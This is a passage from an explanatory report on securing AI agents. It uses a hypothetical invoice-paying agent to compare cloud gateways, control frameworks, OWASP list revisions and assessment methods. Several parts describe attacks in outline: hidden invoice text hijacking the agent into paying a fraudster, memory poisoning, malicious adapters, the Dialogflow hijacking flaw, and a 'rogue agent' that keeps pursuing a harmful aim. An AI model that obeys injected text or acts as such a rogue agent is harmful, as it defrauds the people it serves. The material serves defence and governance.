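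The participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that most criminals would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of real-world frequency. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and developers have since released newer models. Some pre-release testing now includes contests of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes Reflection's first open-weight model, lists Gray Swan's injection arena among its outside evaluations.

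A low success rate per attempt can still leave a serious risk if attackers can keep trying. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

On another Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give about 9.5%, so retrying helped attackers less than the formula predicts. Retrying still raised their chance of success at least fiftyfold, and emailing a hundred invoices costs a fraudster almost nothing. The invoice company could reduce that advantage by limiting how many invoices the agent accepts from one sender and holding those from unknown senders for a clerk to review.

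## Making controls consistent across platforms and frameworks

The invoice agent can pay an account without approval only if the supplier record already contains it, and the agent cannot change that record. Suppose the purchasing department builds a second agent, on a different cloud, to keep supplier details up to date. If a fraudulent email misleads this agent into entering a new bank account, the invoice agent will find the account on file and pay it without approval, even though both agents have followed their own platforms' rules.

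### What SAIF's fourth element asks for

SAIF's fourth element applies once AI has spread through an organisation. In the implementation guide, Google recommends periodically reviewing the models and applications in use, the data used to train and run them, the measures that protect them, incident procedures, and staff training. At the invoice company, this review should reveal that an agent can now edit the supplier record.

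Google also wants organisations to prevent fragmentation by standardising their tools and control frameworks. Overlapping frameworks add complexity and cost, so organisations should use as few as possible. This advice mainly concerns existing security and compliance frameworks, but Google extends it to new ones for AI, which would include SAIF itself.

This element involves two different tasks. Applying the same safeguard on every platform is an engineering task, and its success can be tested. Satisfying several frameworks with one set of controls is mostly a matter of comparing texts and organising evidence. The invoice company could do either without the other. For example, its spreadsheet might match "human approval" to five frameworks while only one of its two agents ever asks for approval.

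Google's examples of the engineering task, in its summary of SAIF, are extending default protections to AI platforms such as Vertex AI, building controls into software development, and offering shared tools such as Perspective API, which scores text for abusive language. The guide includes a principle for reducing the number of frameworks but no method for doing so.

### The same safeguard on every platform

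To apply one rule to every agent, an organisation has to recognise each agent, write the rule in a form that every platform can use, and put the check where the agent cannot avoid it. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes how to do this with a shared identity system, registry, set of policies, gateway and log. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google launched its gateway and registry in April 2026. Google made them generally available in July.

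Each agent has its own identity, and the registry lists the approved tools, connectors and other agents. The gateway handles the network traffic between agents and these destinations. It blocks every connection unless a policy allows that agent to reach that destination. It can also filter content, limit spending on model use and apply rules written in plain language, such as a ban on combining certain tools. It logs each interaction.

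If the invoice company routed both agents' traffic through one such gateway, it could block both from using the tool that changes bank details. Investigators could also trace a disputed payment from the email the purchasing agent read to the transfer the invoice agent made. With separate logs, they would first have to work out that two entries with different names referred to the same supplier.

Google recommends setting up identities, destinations and policies before the gateway, and offers an audit mode that reports what the policies would have blocked. A trial in this mode might show that the invoice agent relies on an unregistered currency service, before enforcing the policies causes payments to fail.

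A central policy can still miss an agent. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* warns that an agent deployed without a certain identity setting runs under a default account and silently disappears from the list administrators use when writing plain-language policies. An administrator could select every agent on that list and wrongly believe that the policy covers every deployed agent.

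Customers want central registers partly because they lost track of earlier automated systems. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a manager at the retailer Best Buy on service accounts without owners and permissions that kept growing. WellSky, a health software company, uses its registry to keep unvetted agents out of production. These statements from Google's customers at a product launch explain the demand but include no data on whether incidents fell.

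### How far the cloud providers' controls extend

In November 2026 Google extended common controls to more of the places where agents run. Help Net Security lists the Gemini agent platform, Google's Kubernetes service, Cloud Run (which runs packaged programs without the customer managing servers) and the new Agent Compute Engine. A company that moves its agent between these should therefore repeat less security work.

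Coverage outside Google's cloud is less mature. The gateway version for Kubernetes clusters elsewhere is in limited preview. Google's identity tokens for outside services, also in preview, let AWS recognise an agent, but AWS would then apply the company's own AWS access rules.

Google can avoid this problem for its office applications by placing the checks next to the data. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) announced new controls for Google Workspace on 24 November. From 1 February 2027, agents will have to use Google's own MCP servers or command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Google will check each request against the organisation's permissions, data-loss rules and document labels. A user will have to confirm before an agent sends an email or makes bulk edits.

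If the invoice company used Gmail, both agents would be subject to these checks, whichever cloud they ran on. In Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, Google Cloud vice-president Michael Gerstenhaber similarly says that access to a sensitive database should work "the same way every time". However, ordinary applications can keep using the older Workspace interfaces, so the requirement depends on telling agents from applications, which may be difficult when a conventional program calls a model at one step.

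Microsoft puts more emphasis on keeping an inventory of agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May, and the service covers agents built with other companies' products. At its November conference, Microsoft extended agent identity, governance and cost controls across Azure, its AI development platform Foundry, its identity service Entra and its security service Defender, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). It also announced a standalone AI gateway. A register helps a company find an agent's owner, but the number of registrations doesn't show how many of those agents operate under a policy that would stop a bad payment.

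AWS divides the work among the services of its AgentCore platform, including identity, a tool gateway, policy and monitoring. The policy service, which AWS announced in December 2025, checks tool calls at the gateway against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. This resembles Google's arrangement more than Microsoft's register. A company with agents on all three clouds would still have to write each rule separately for each cloud, and the versions could differ.

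Security products that work across cloud platforms solve part of the problem. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, can examine agents on AgentCore, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce as well as on Google's platform, according to Google Cloud. This lets a security team see its agents in one place, but the team still has to remove any risky permissions it finds.

An independent gateway can apply the rule itself. The open-source program agentgateway runs on all three clouds, but agentgateway's *cloud providers* lists a different way of proving identity to the model service on each: a role on AWS, a service account on Google Cloud, and an identity managed through Entra on Azure. The company can therefore reuse its gateway rules but has to set up and check three identity systems.

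### Several frameworks, one set of controls

The invoice company's customers may ask for evidence under different frameworks, such as the ETSI standard for a British customer, NIST's catalogue for an American bank, and ISO/IEC 42001 for an insurer. All three will probably ask about human oversight. Unless the company has some way to connect their questions, it will write three answers and collect the same evidence three times.

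A crosswalk matches two frameworks. For *n* frameworks, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2,

so eight frameworks need 28 crosswalks. If the company instead matches each framework to one common set of controls, it needs only eight mappings. A ninth framework would add eight crosswalks under the first method and one mapping under the second.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix can serve as such a common set. Its first edition, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and builds on the alliance's older matrix for cloud services. The alliance has mapped it to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act, among others. The matrix also lists the parties responsible for a control, such as the cloud provider, the model provider or the application provider. A company can organize its evidence by the matrix's control objectives and use the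 mappings to answer a particular customer's questions.

A common control saves work, but two entries can both match it without matching each other. Suppose the common control is "keep logs of agent activity". One framework requires a record of every tool call, and another requires the company to keep its logs for six months. Both requirements match the common control, but a company that recorded every tool call and deleted the records after a week would satisfy only the first.

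A useful mapping therefore has to describe how the two entries in each match relate. NIST's 2024 guide to mapping, IR 8477, uses five relationships from set theory: two entries can be equal, one can be a subset or a superset of the other, they can intersect, or they can be unrelated. The Cloud Security Alliance grades the gap in a match as none, partial or full. A spreadsheet that marks matches only with ticks omits this information, and readers tend to assume a tick means "equal".

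### One requirement in three frameworks

The invoice company requires a clerk to approve any payment to an account that is not on file. The table compares this rule with the closest entry in each of three documents.

| Document and entry | What the entry requires | Who has to act | What a simple match loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF, Agent User Control | The user's approval when an agent changes user data or acts for the user | Model consumer | The entry covers many more actions than payments to new accounts |
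| SP 800-53, AC-03(02), dual authorisation | Two authorised people for actions that the organisation specifies | The organisation that runs the system | The company's rule involves only one person |
| UK code and ETSI standard, principle on human responsibility | The means for human oversight, with working technical measures where oversight is a risk control | Developers and system operators | The entry doesn't mention payments, new accounts or a number of approvers |

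The SAIF entry covers even routine emails, so the company's rule satisfies only a small part of it. Marking Agent User Control as complete would be wrong.

SP 800-53 is stricter about who counts as an approver. If the agent proposes the payment and the clerk approves it, only the clerk's approval counts, because an agent is not an authorised person. The company would need a second clerk. However, the organisation chooses which actions need dual authorisation, and none of NIST's standard baselines includes this enhancement. Two companies could therefore both apply the moderate baseline in full while only one of them required any second approval.

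The UK code is the easiest to satisfy on paper because it leaves the design to the developer and operator. But it also divides responsibilities between roles. If the company bought the agent as a finished service, the supplier might have to build the approval screen while the company decided who used it. If a crosswalk lists only the requirement, each could assume the other had done the work.

The company could have two clerks check each new account against its own records. This control would provide evidence under all three entries and exceed what the UK code requires. But it would leave most of the SAIF entry unaddressed, because choosing the strictest version of a requirement only resolves differences in strictness. It doesn't extend the company's rule to actions the rule never covered.

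### Studies of framework coverage

The first edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository (August 2024) compared 43 classifications of AI risk against 23 types of risk to show what each left out. The average document covered 34% of the types, and the most complete covered about 70%. The comparison ranged well beyond security, so low coverage often reflects a document's narrow subject rather than an oversight.

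*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) identified 136 security concerns across three governance documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI. By the paper's measures, NIST's framework left about 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

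These percentages depend on the researchers' own list of concerns and severity scores, and on which documents they chose to assess. NIST wrote its risk framework for all AI risks and keeps detailed security controls in SP 800-53, so an organisation that uses both has fewer gaps than the study suggests. Covering a risk also means little if the document gives it only one vague sentence.

Google advises keeping the number of frameworks small, but the studies suggest that overlap alone is not enough reason to drop one. Even if two frameworks overlap by 90%, the remaining 10% may contain the only control for a risk the company has. Before dropping a framework, the company should review the entries that had no match in the common set and decide what to do about each.

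### The case against harmonising

A shared control can fail everywhere at once. Suppose a company runs agents on ten platforms, each with its own control that has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

With one shared control of the same quality, the chance that any platform is affected falls to 2%, but a fault affects all ten. The expected number of affected platforms is 0.2 in either case. Sharing the control makes failures rarer but larger, which is worse if the company could survive losing one agent but not all of them.

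In July, SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reported a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. Agents in the same project shared an environment for running code, so an attacker who compromised one could potentially have controlled all the others, and Google's logging service would have shown almost nothing. Google fixed the flaw between April and June.

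The agents here shared the environment they ran in, not a policy, so the flaw is a stronger argument for isolating agents from each other than against giving them the same rules. It is still relevant to gateways, since a compromised gateway could affect every agent behind it. It also shows an advantage of central services, because Google could repair the platform without waiting for each customer to fix its own copy.

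Controlling agents across clouds adds another kind of exposure, because a supplier that manages agents in many customers' clouds usually needs standing access to those clouds. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on customers of Qubole, a data-processing company. The attacker used credentials from a Qubole account to enter several customers' AWS environments through access the customers had granted Qubole. The case didn't involve AI agents, but a supplier of central agent controls could hold similar access.

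Supporters of harmonisation can reply that a company can enforce one policy through several systems. It can run separate gateways with the same rules, introduce changes on one before the others, and keep a copy of the logs outside the platform. Google applies its content filter, Model Armor, at the agent gateway, the agent runtime and its MCP servers, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*. The same filter would probably miss the same attacks in all three places, so a second kind of check also helps for the most serious actions.

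The commercial objection is that the company supplying the common standard gains power over its customers. After February 2027, developers of competing agents will reach Workspace data only through interfaces that Google runs. Google's new terms also limit them to keeping technical information, such as memory indexes and user profiles, for 30 days. The limit protects customers if a developer is careless or suffers a breach. It also serves Google's commercial interest, because it makes it harder for a competing agent to build up long-term knowledge of a customer's work.

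Bain & Company's *google cloud next 2026 the agentic enterprise control plane comes into view* describes Google's strategy as staying open to different models and partners while centralising governance, identity and monitoring. If that is right, a customer could replace its model fairly easily but still find it expensive to leave Google, because its policies, agent identities and logs would be in Google's formats.

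Open standards and software weaken this objection. Google's agent identities use SPIFFE, and its gateway can hand authorisation decisions to a third party's system. Agentgateway was donated to the Linux Foundation in 2025 and became a project of the Agentic AI Foundation in 2026, so no single cloud provider owns it. A small company may still prefer one provider's complete service, since running its own gateway takes skills it may not have. It can make switching providers easier by writing down each rule in plain language, with test requests and expected decisions for checking a new platform.

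Making controls consistent also risks limiting them to what every platform can do. If one of the invoice company's clouds could control access to the payment tool but not inspect the account number, a single rule for both clouds could not depend on the account number. The phrase "right fit" in Google's guide leaves room for a common minimum, with stricter rules where the danger is greater.

The invoice company can protect suppliers' bank details without harmonising controls across the two clouds. It can require a clerk to approve any change of account in the supplier record system, whether a person or software requests it. The purchasing agent then couldn't put the fraudster's account on file by itself, and the rule would still apply if the company moved to a third cloud.

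## How the frameworks change between versions

The invoice company now has a clerk approve every change to a supplier's bank details, and it has matched this rule to entries in several frameworks. Each match holds only for the versions the company compared. When a publisher revises a framework, the rule stays the same, but the company's reference may point to a different risk or to nothing.

The effect on existing references depends on the kind of revision:

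| Change | Example | Effect on existing references |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an extension | Google's map for agents | They still work but may miss the new material |
| Splitting off a new list | OWASP's separate list for agents | One safeguard may need references to two lists |
| Merging, dropping or reordering entries | OWASP's list for LLM applications | A number may come to mean a different risk |
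| Turning prose into structured data | CoSAI's Risk Map | Software can check them once somebody has converted them |
| Passing to another body | SAIF's data to CoSAI, the UK code to ETSI | Two versions may exist, with different owners |

### SAIF from six elements to version 2.0

Google's June 2023 framework had six elements, all of them activities, such as extending detection and harmonising platform controls. In October 2024 Google added a self-assessment questionnaire and the Risk Map, which is organised by risk. The elements and risks don't correspond one to one. For example, the fourth element, harmonising controls, has no matching entry among the map's 15 risks, because inconsistent controls can worsen almost any of them.

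OASIS Open announced on 16 September 2025 that Google had donated the SAIF data to CoSAI. Google still publishes its own map, so its version and CoSAI's can diverge. Changes to CoSAI's version are easier to track because its public repository records every edit. The donation also gave other companies a say in the content, though Google kept some influence. According to CoSAI, David LaBianca of Google co-chairs the coalition's governing board with Omar Santos of Cisco.

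SAIF 2.0 followed on 6 October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) lists "three new elements": a risk map for agents, security features for Google's own agents, and the donation to CoSAI made three weeks earlier. These are not additions to the original six elements, and only the risk map changed the guidance that an outside company would follow.

The agent map added more detailed components, but both risks Google lists for these components were already among the 15 on the main map. Google marks only one of the agent map's three controls, Agent Observability, as new.

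Version 2.0 was therefore a modest revision, and existing references to SAIF's risks remained valid. The invoice company would still have work to do, because Google expanded its description of Sensitive Data Disclosure without changing the risk's name. The description now covers an agent that puts confidential data in a web address or shares a document with an attacker. A company that had assessed only what its model might reveal in an answer would have to assess the risk again.

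SAIF identifies risks by name instead of number, which causes a smaller problem when the names don't match. Google's agent page links the Agent Permissions control to "Insecure Integrated System", while the main map has "Insecure Integrated Component". A person will guess that these are the same risk, but a program that matches names exactly will treat them as different risks.

Google's newer introductions to SAIF largely omit the six elements. In January 2026, Curry and Chuvakin (2026) described SAIF in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* through the map's four groups of components and its 15 risks. Google's home page for the framework did much the same in late November, and it didn't mention the six elements or give a version number. The elements remain in the launch post and the implementation guide, and Google doesn't appear to have withdrawn them. Version 2.0 seems to be the latest that Google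 has numbered. A company that cites SAIF should therefore record which page it read and when.

Curry and Chuvakin also introduced a paper on applying SAIF's controls with Google Cloud products. It advises developers to pass the user's own identity and permissions to every tool an agent reaches, and to avoid service accounts with broad access. Keeping this advice outside the framework makes sense because products change faster than the principle of least privilege. But a company can then follow the current controls and still miss the current advice on implementing them.

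### The supply chain entry in OWASP's LLM list

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications has changed more often. In an early draft, OWASP (2023) put the supply chain fifth, followed by Permission Issues and Data Leakage. The supply chain was still fifth in version 1.1, dated 16 October 2023, but the next two entries had become Sensitive Information Disclosure and Insecure Plugin Design. For that edition, OWASP (2023) drew on nearly 500 experts, who wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow the list to ten.

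OWASP's 2023 supply chain entry covers outdated software packages, pretrained models, training data and plugins from third parties. Advice on writing one's own plugins is in a separate entry, LLM07. OWASP already recommended signing models and code, but noted that software bills of materials did not yet cover models or datasets.

The edition labelled 2025, which OWASP (2024) dates to 17 November 2024, moved the supply chain up to third. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* adds several ways in which an attacker can reach a model:

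- Adapters: a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file that changes the behaviour of a larger model. A malicious one can compromise a sound base model.
- Merging and conversion: developers combine models or convert them to other formats on shared services, where an attacker can insert malicious code.
- Models on devices: an attacker can take apart a phone app, replace its model and distribute the altered app.

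The entry also covers licensing and suggests that companies begin to evaluate AI bills of materials. These additions could matter to the invoice company. If it had fine-tuned its model with LoRA, it would have a separate adapter file, and using a checklist based on the 2023 entry, it might verify the base model but forget the adapter.

In OWASP's 2026 edition, from August, the supply chain fell one place to fourth because Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. The lower rank doesn't mean that OWASP found supply chains safer. SC Media describes a similar scope for the supply chain entry, covering third-party models, training data, adapters and other model artefacts.

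OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and could classify 6,639 of them. A vote of practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose two places. So readers can't tell from an entry's rank alone whether it moved because OWASP has new evidence about it, experts have changed their minds, or another entry has overtaken it.

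Limiting the list to exactly ten entries also forces some removals. The 2025 edition added entries for leaked system prompts and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical forms in which many systems store text for searching. It dropped Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft. Plugins were probably no less important by then, since Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in the month the edition came out and agents were about to acquire many more of them. Excessive Agency still covered part of the subject, such as a plugin's permissions, but readers looking for advice on plugins no longer had an entry with that name.

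### A separate list for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, OWASP's LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, using tools and memory and affecting other systems. The security company Aikido adds that agents work across many steps, assemble their tools while running and reuse memory between sessions, all of which affect how an attack spreads. Aikido also reports that the agentic list introduces "least agency", the principle of giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks.

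OWASP also had a practical reason to list the ten agent risks separately, since adding them to a list of ten would have left no room for other risks.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first entries. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, gives the official names of several entries. The examples here apply the full list to the invoice company.

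| Entry | Risk | Example at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent forwards the mailbox through its approved email connector |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses a clerk's login for a task the clerk never gave it |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A supplier rewrites a tool description |
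| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | An attachment leads the agent to write and run a harmful script |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | The agent remembers false bank details and uses them next month |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone alters a message from the purchasing agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One wrong supplier record causes dozens of wrong payments |
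| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A clerk approves a payment because the agent's explanation is convincing |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent keeps pursuing a harmful aim after the original attack is over |

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes goal hijacking and rogue agents as risks with no equivalent in a single exchange with a model. The distinction is clearer for rogue agents than for goal hijacking, which often begins with an ordinary prompt injection. Both lists have an entry for the supply chain. For the invoice company, LLM04:2026 covers the downloaded model, while ASI04 better fits a connector whose description can change overnight.

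Google described agents in more detail but filed their failures under two existing risks, so older references stayed valid. OWASP instead gave agents a separate list of ten entries, which lets a company make different people responsible for agents' memory and for communication between agents. But OWASP's two lists overlap, so the company has to consult both for its one invoice agent and decide where to record a safeguard that fits entries in each.

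OWASP published the agentic list in December 2025, labelled it 2026, and does not seem to have issued a newer edition. In September 2026, it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance towards enforcing rules on running agents (OWASP, 2026). It has also published other material on agents since the list appeared, including a second version of its guide *Securing Agentic Applications* in November 2026. Neither the standard nor the guide replaces the list of risks.

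### Small releases of MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE now publishes it as versioned data with a changelog, usually with several releases a year. In October 2025, MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on agents, including poisoning an agent's memory and using its tools to send data out of an organisation.

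MITRE gives each new ATLAS technique a new identifier, so existing identifiers stay the same. For example, OWASP's 2023 list links to AML.T0010, which MITRE then called "ML Supply Chain Compromise". MITRE has since changed "ML" to "AI" in the name, but the identifier still refers to the same technique. The identifiers also don't reflect rank, so MITRE doesn't have to change them when one technique becomes more urgent than another.

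ATLAS can use such identifiers because it is a reference work that can include as many techniques as researchers document. Ranking is of little use in a long list, though in a short one it helps a team remember that prompt injection is number one. The disadvantage of frequent releases is that somebody has to follow them. If the invoice company had compared its controls with ATLAS in September 2025 and planned to do so again a year later, it would have missed the new entries on agent memory for most of that year.

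### Updating a table from 2023

Suppose the invoice company wrote its table of controls in late 2023, when it was planning the agent, and gave each control one OWASP number. It now wants to use the 2026 edition.

| Control | 2023 reference | Closest 2026 entry | What the old number means in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming invoices | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Prompt Injection |
| Check output before it reaches the payment connector | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM10 | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
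| Review invoices before training | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM05 | Excessive Agency |
| Limit the number of requests | LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM06 | Supply Chain |
| Verify models and connectors | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM04, with ASI04 for connectors | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Keep bank details out of answers | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Unbounded Consumption |
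| Use separate fields for account and amount | LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | None; partly LLM03 and ASI02 | Misinformation |
| Require approval for new accounts | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM03 | Hidden Context Exposure |
| Compare the agent's summary with the invoice | LLM09 Overreliance | LLM07 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| Encrypt the stored weights | LLM10 Model Theft | None; partly LLM06 | Improper Output Handling |

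Only LLM01 still means what it meant in 2023. Seven of the other references need new numbers, and two have no single successor. A program checking the table for broken references would find no errors, because all ten old numbers exist in the new list. An auditor who looked up LLM05 in the 2026 edition would conclude that the company verifies its models to prevent data poisoning, and might ask why it has no supply chain control.

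The company has to decide what to cite for the controls tied to the two entries without successors. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Unbounded Consumption covers intellectual property theft through model cloning, but encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent someone from cloning a model through its answers. The company should keep the encryption control and cite something else for it, such as SAIF's Model Exfiltration. For the separate payment fields, OWASP's 2023 text is still the most direct advice, since it warns against plugins that accept all their parameters as one piece of text.

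Some entries have also expanded, so correcting their numbers is not enough. Invicti reports that Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, so a filter that reads only email text would miss an instruction in a scanned invoice. Unbounded Consumption now focuses on attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker, and OWASP no longer considers it sufficient to limit the number of requests. The company would have to add a spending cap as well as change LLM04 to LLM06.

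Finally, the company needs to consider two entries missing from its table. Hidden Context Exposure applies to the agent's standing instructions and tool definitions, which OWASP advises developers to treat as discoverable. The company should check that the instructions contain no passwords and that any payment limits are also set elsewhere. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses applies if the agent searches past invoices through an embedding database. Otherwise, the company can record the entry as not applicable.

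F5's *AI Security* shows the same problem on a small scale. A series of articles on the technology company's community site had covered LLM01 to LLM04 in version 1.1's order when the 2025 edition appeared. The next topic, the supply chain, had moved from LLM05 to LLM03, a number the series had already used for another topic.

### Stable identifiers and prompt revision

OWASP has partly fixed this problem by adding the year to its identifiers. Version 1.1 used plain LLM05, but LLM03:2025 and LLM03:2026 are distinct, and each will always refer to the same entry. This only works if people include the year when they cite an entry. For example, the 2025 supply chain entry cites "A06:2021" from OWASP's web application list, so readers can still find the right text even though the newer web list has expanded that subject and moved it to third place.

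When NIST withdraws a control from SP 800-53, it leaves the number in place, with a note on where the content went, and doesn't reuse it. AC-06 has meant least privilege through several revisions, and a company that cites a withdrawn control can see from the note that it has to update the reference. OWASP could do the same by giving each risk a permanent code and publishing its rank separately. The list would be slightly harder to remember, but most of the numbers in the invoice company's table would still be correct.

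Permanent codes can make a changed risk look unchanged. LLM01 has kept its number and name since 2023 while its scope has grown, and SAIF's Sensitive Data Disclosure has changed in the same way. A company that marked either as complete three years ago would see no reason to review it again. The version is therefore needed even when the identifier stays the same.

OWASP's 2025 edition linked to other frameworks in each entry. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition instead has one appendix that maps the ten risks to nine frameworks and states the version of each. Readers can therefore tell exactly what OWASP compared, but any technique MITRE later adds to ATLAS will be missing until OWASP updates the appendix.

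Keeping such mappings current quickly becomes more work as entries and frameworks are added. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 entries from four OWASP lists to 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 possible combinations. A new edition of one ten-entry list affects up to 250 of them, and a new version of one outside framework affects up to 51. Many combinations will have no mapping, and entries that are only reordered just need new numbers. But someone has to read both texts for each changed entry, which is a reason to revise less often.

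The case for revising quickly is that new attacks appear between editions. In the more than 20 months between OWASP's 2025 and 2026 LLM lists, the Model Context Protocol grew from a new proposal to a common way of connecting agents, and attackers published the malicious email package and skills described earlier. The agentic list filled part of the gap after 13 months. A company that relied on the 2025 LLM list alone would have had advice on suppliers and excessive permissions, but no entry for a tool description that changes after approval.

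These aims conflict less than they seem to, because most of the disruption comes from reusing numbers, and a publisher can add a risk at any time without doing that. The invoice company can also protect itself by giving each control its own permanent code, such as PAY-04 for the approval of new accounts, and using that code in its procedures, contracts and logs. A separate column can hold the matching OWASP entry, "LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency", and the date somebody last compared the two. When OWASP publishes another edition, the company has to review that column, but the clerk's instructions and the rule in the supplier record system can stay the same.

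## How controls are assessed and what the evidence shows

Under PAY-04, a clerk has to approve any payment the invoice agent proposes to a new account. A customer or insurer who wants to rely on this control needs to know three things about it:

- Existence: the company has written the rule and built the approval screen.
- Operation: the platform holds every such payment until a clerk has checked it.
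- Effect: the company loses less to fraud than it would without the rule.

A control can exist without operating, for instance if an engineer switches off the approval screen to clear a backlog. It can also operate without having any effect, as when a clerk phones the supplier about every new account but uses the number printed on the fraudulent invoice.

| Method | Existence | Operation | Effect |
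|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Yes, if the answers are honest and well informed | Only the respondent's opinion | No |
| Certification | Yes, within the audited scope | Partly, from samples of records | No |
| Red teaming | Yes, for controls that the attack reaches | Yes, against the attacks tried | Partly, if testers repeat the attacks without the control |
| Incident data | Sometimes, after an investigation | Mostly failures, rarely successes | Only with a comparison group |

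### Google's self-assessment

Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is an online questionnaire for security practitioners. The first question is about how the organisation uses generative AI. Of the other 12, ten cover safeguards, such as a complete inventory of models, datasets and code. The remaining two cover whether the organisation uses sensitive user data to train, tune or evaluate models, and whether it builds or deploys agents. The resulting report separately lists relevant risks and risks the organisation has mitigated, with suggested controls.

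Suppose the invoice company admits that it can't detect and correct malicious changes to its fine-tuning data. Google links the question about such changes to Data Poisoning, along with questions about inventory, access, tamper detection and the security of development tools. For this risk, the report suggests sanitising training data, using secure-by-default tools, managing integrity and controlling access. An engineer could start by recording a hash of the approved invoice dataset and restricting who can add to it.

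The answers depend heavily on who gives them. Google asks about "robust" access controls without defining the word or asking for evidence. An engineer thinking only of the live weights might say yes when a colleague who remembers an unprotected test copy would say no. Google says the results are for information only and recommends consulting a security professional. It doesn't collect the answers, which protects respondents but makes it impossible to use the tool to measure how common each weakness is.

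The questionnaire is least useful for agents. The only question linked to Rogue Actions is whether the organisation builds or deploys agents. No question covers user approval, agent permissions or logging, the controls Google recommends on its agent map. The invoice company would therefore give the same answers with or without PAY-04. Google introduced the questionnaire a year before the agent map, which may explain the omission.

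### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. For certification, an outside auditor normally starts by reviewing documents. These include the scope of the system, the risk assessment, the assessment of effects on people, and a statement of which of the standard's controls the organisation applies and why it omits the others. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to check that they follow the documents. Shorter audits usually follow each year, with a full recertification after three years.

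At the invoice company, an auditor might pick ten new supplier accounts from March and ask for the clerk's approval of each. If two approvals were missing, the company would have to find the cause and correct it. Certification can therefore provide some evidence that a control is operating, but the auditor works from the company's own records, so a payment that bypassed both the approval screen and the log might never appear in the sample.

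An auditor of a management system doesn't normally test how the agent responds to a malicious invoice. The standard also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so two certified companies could set very different payment limits. Buyers also need to check what the certificate covers, because one for a company's customer chatbot provides no assurance about its payment agent.

### STAR for AI

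The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* also describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification modestly, as showing that a management system exists. The alliance's assurance programme, STAR for AI, adds specific security controls from its AI Controls Matrix. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) dates the programme to October 2025 and argues that regulators already recognised the older STAR scheme for cloud services as evidence of systematic governance.

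At Level 1, an organisation completes a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ about how it implements the matrix, and posts the answers in a public registry. No outside auditor checks them. The organisation can also submit the answers to Valid-AI-ted, which Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) describes as an automated quality check that uses a language model. This can expose vague or incomplete answers, but the model grades only the written description of a control, so a well-written account of a broken approval screen could still score well.

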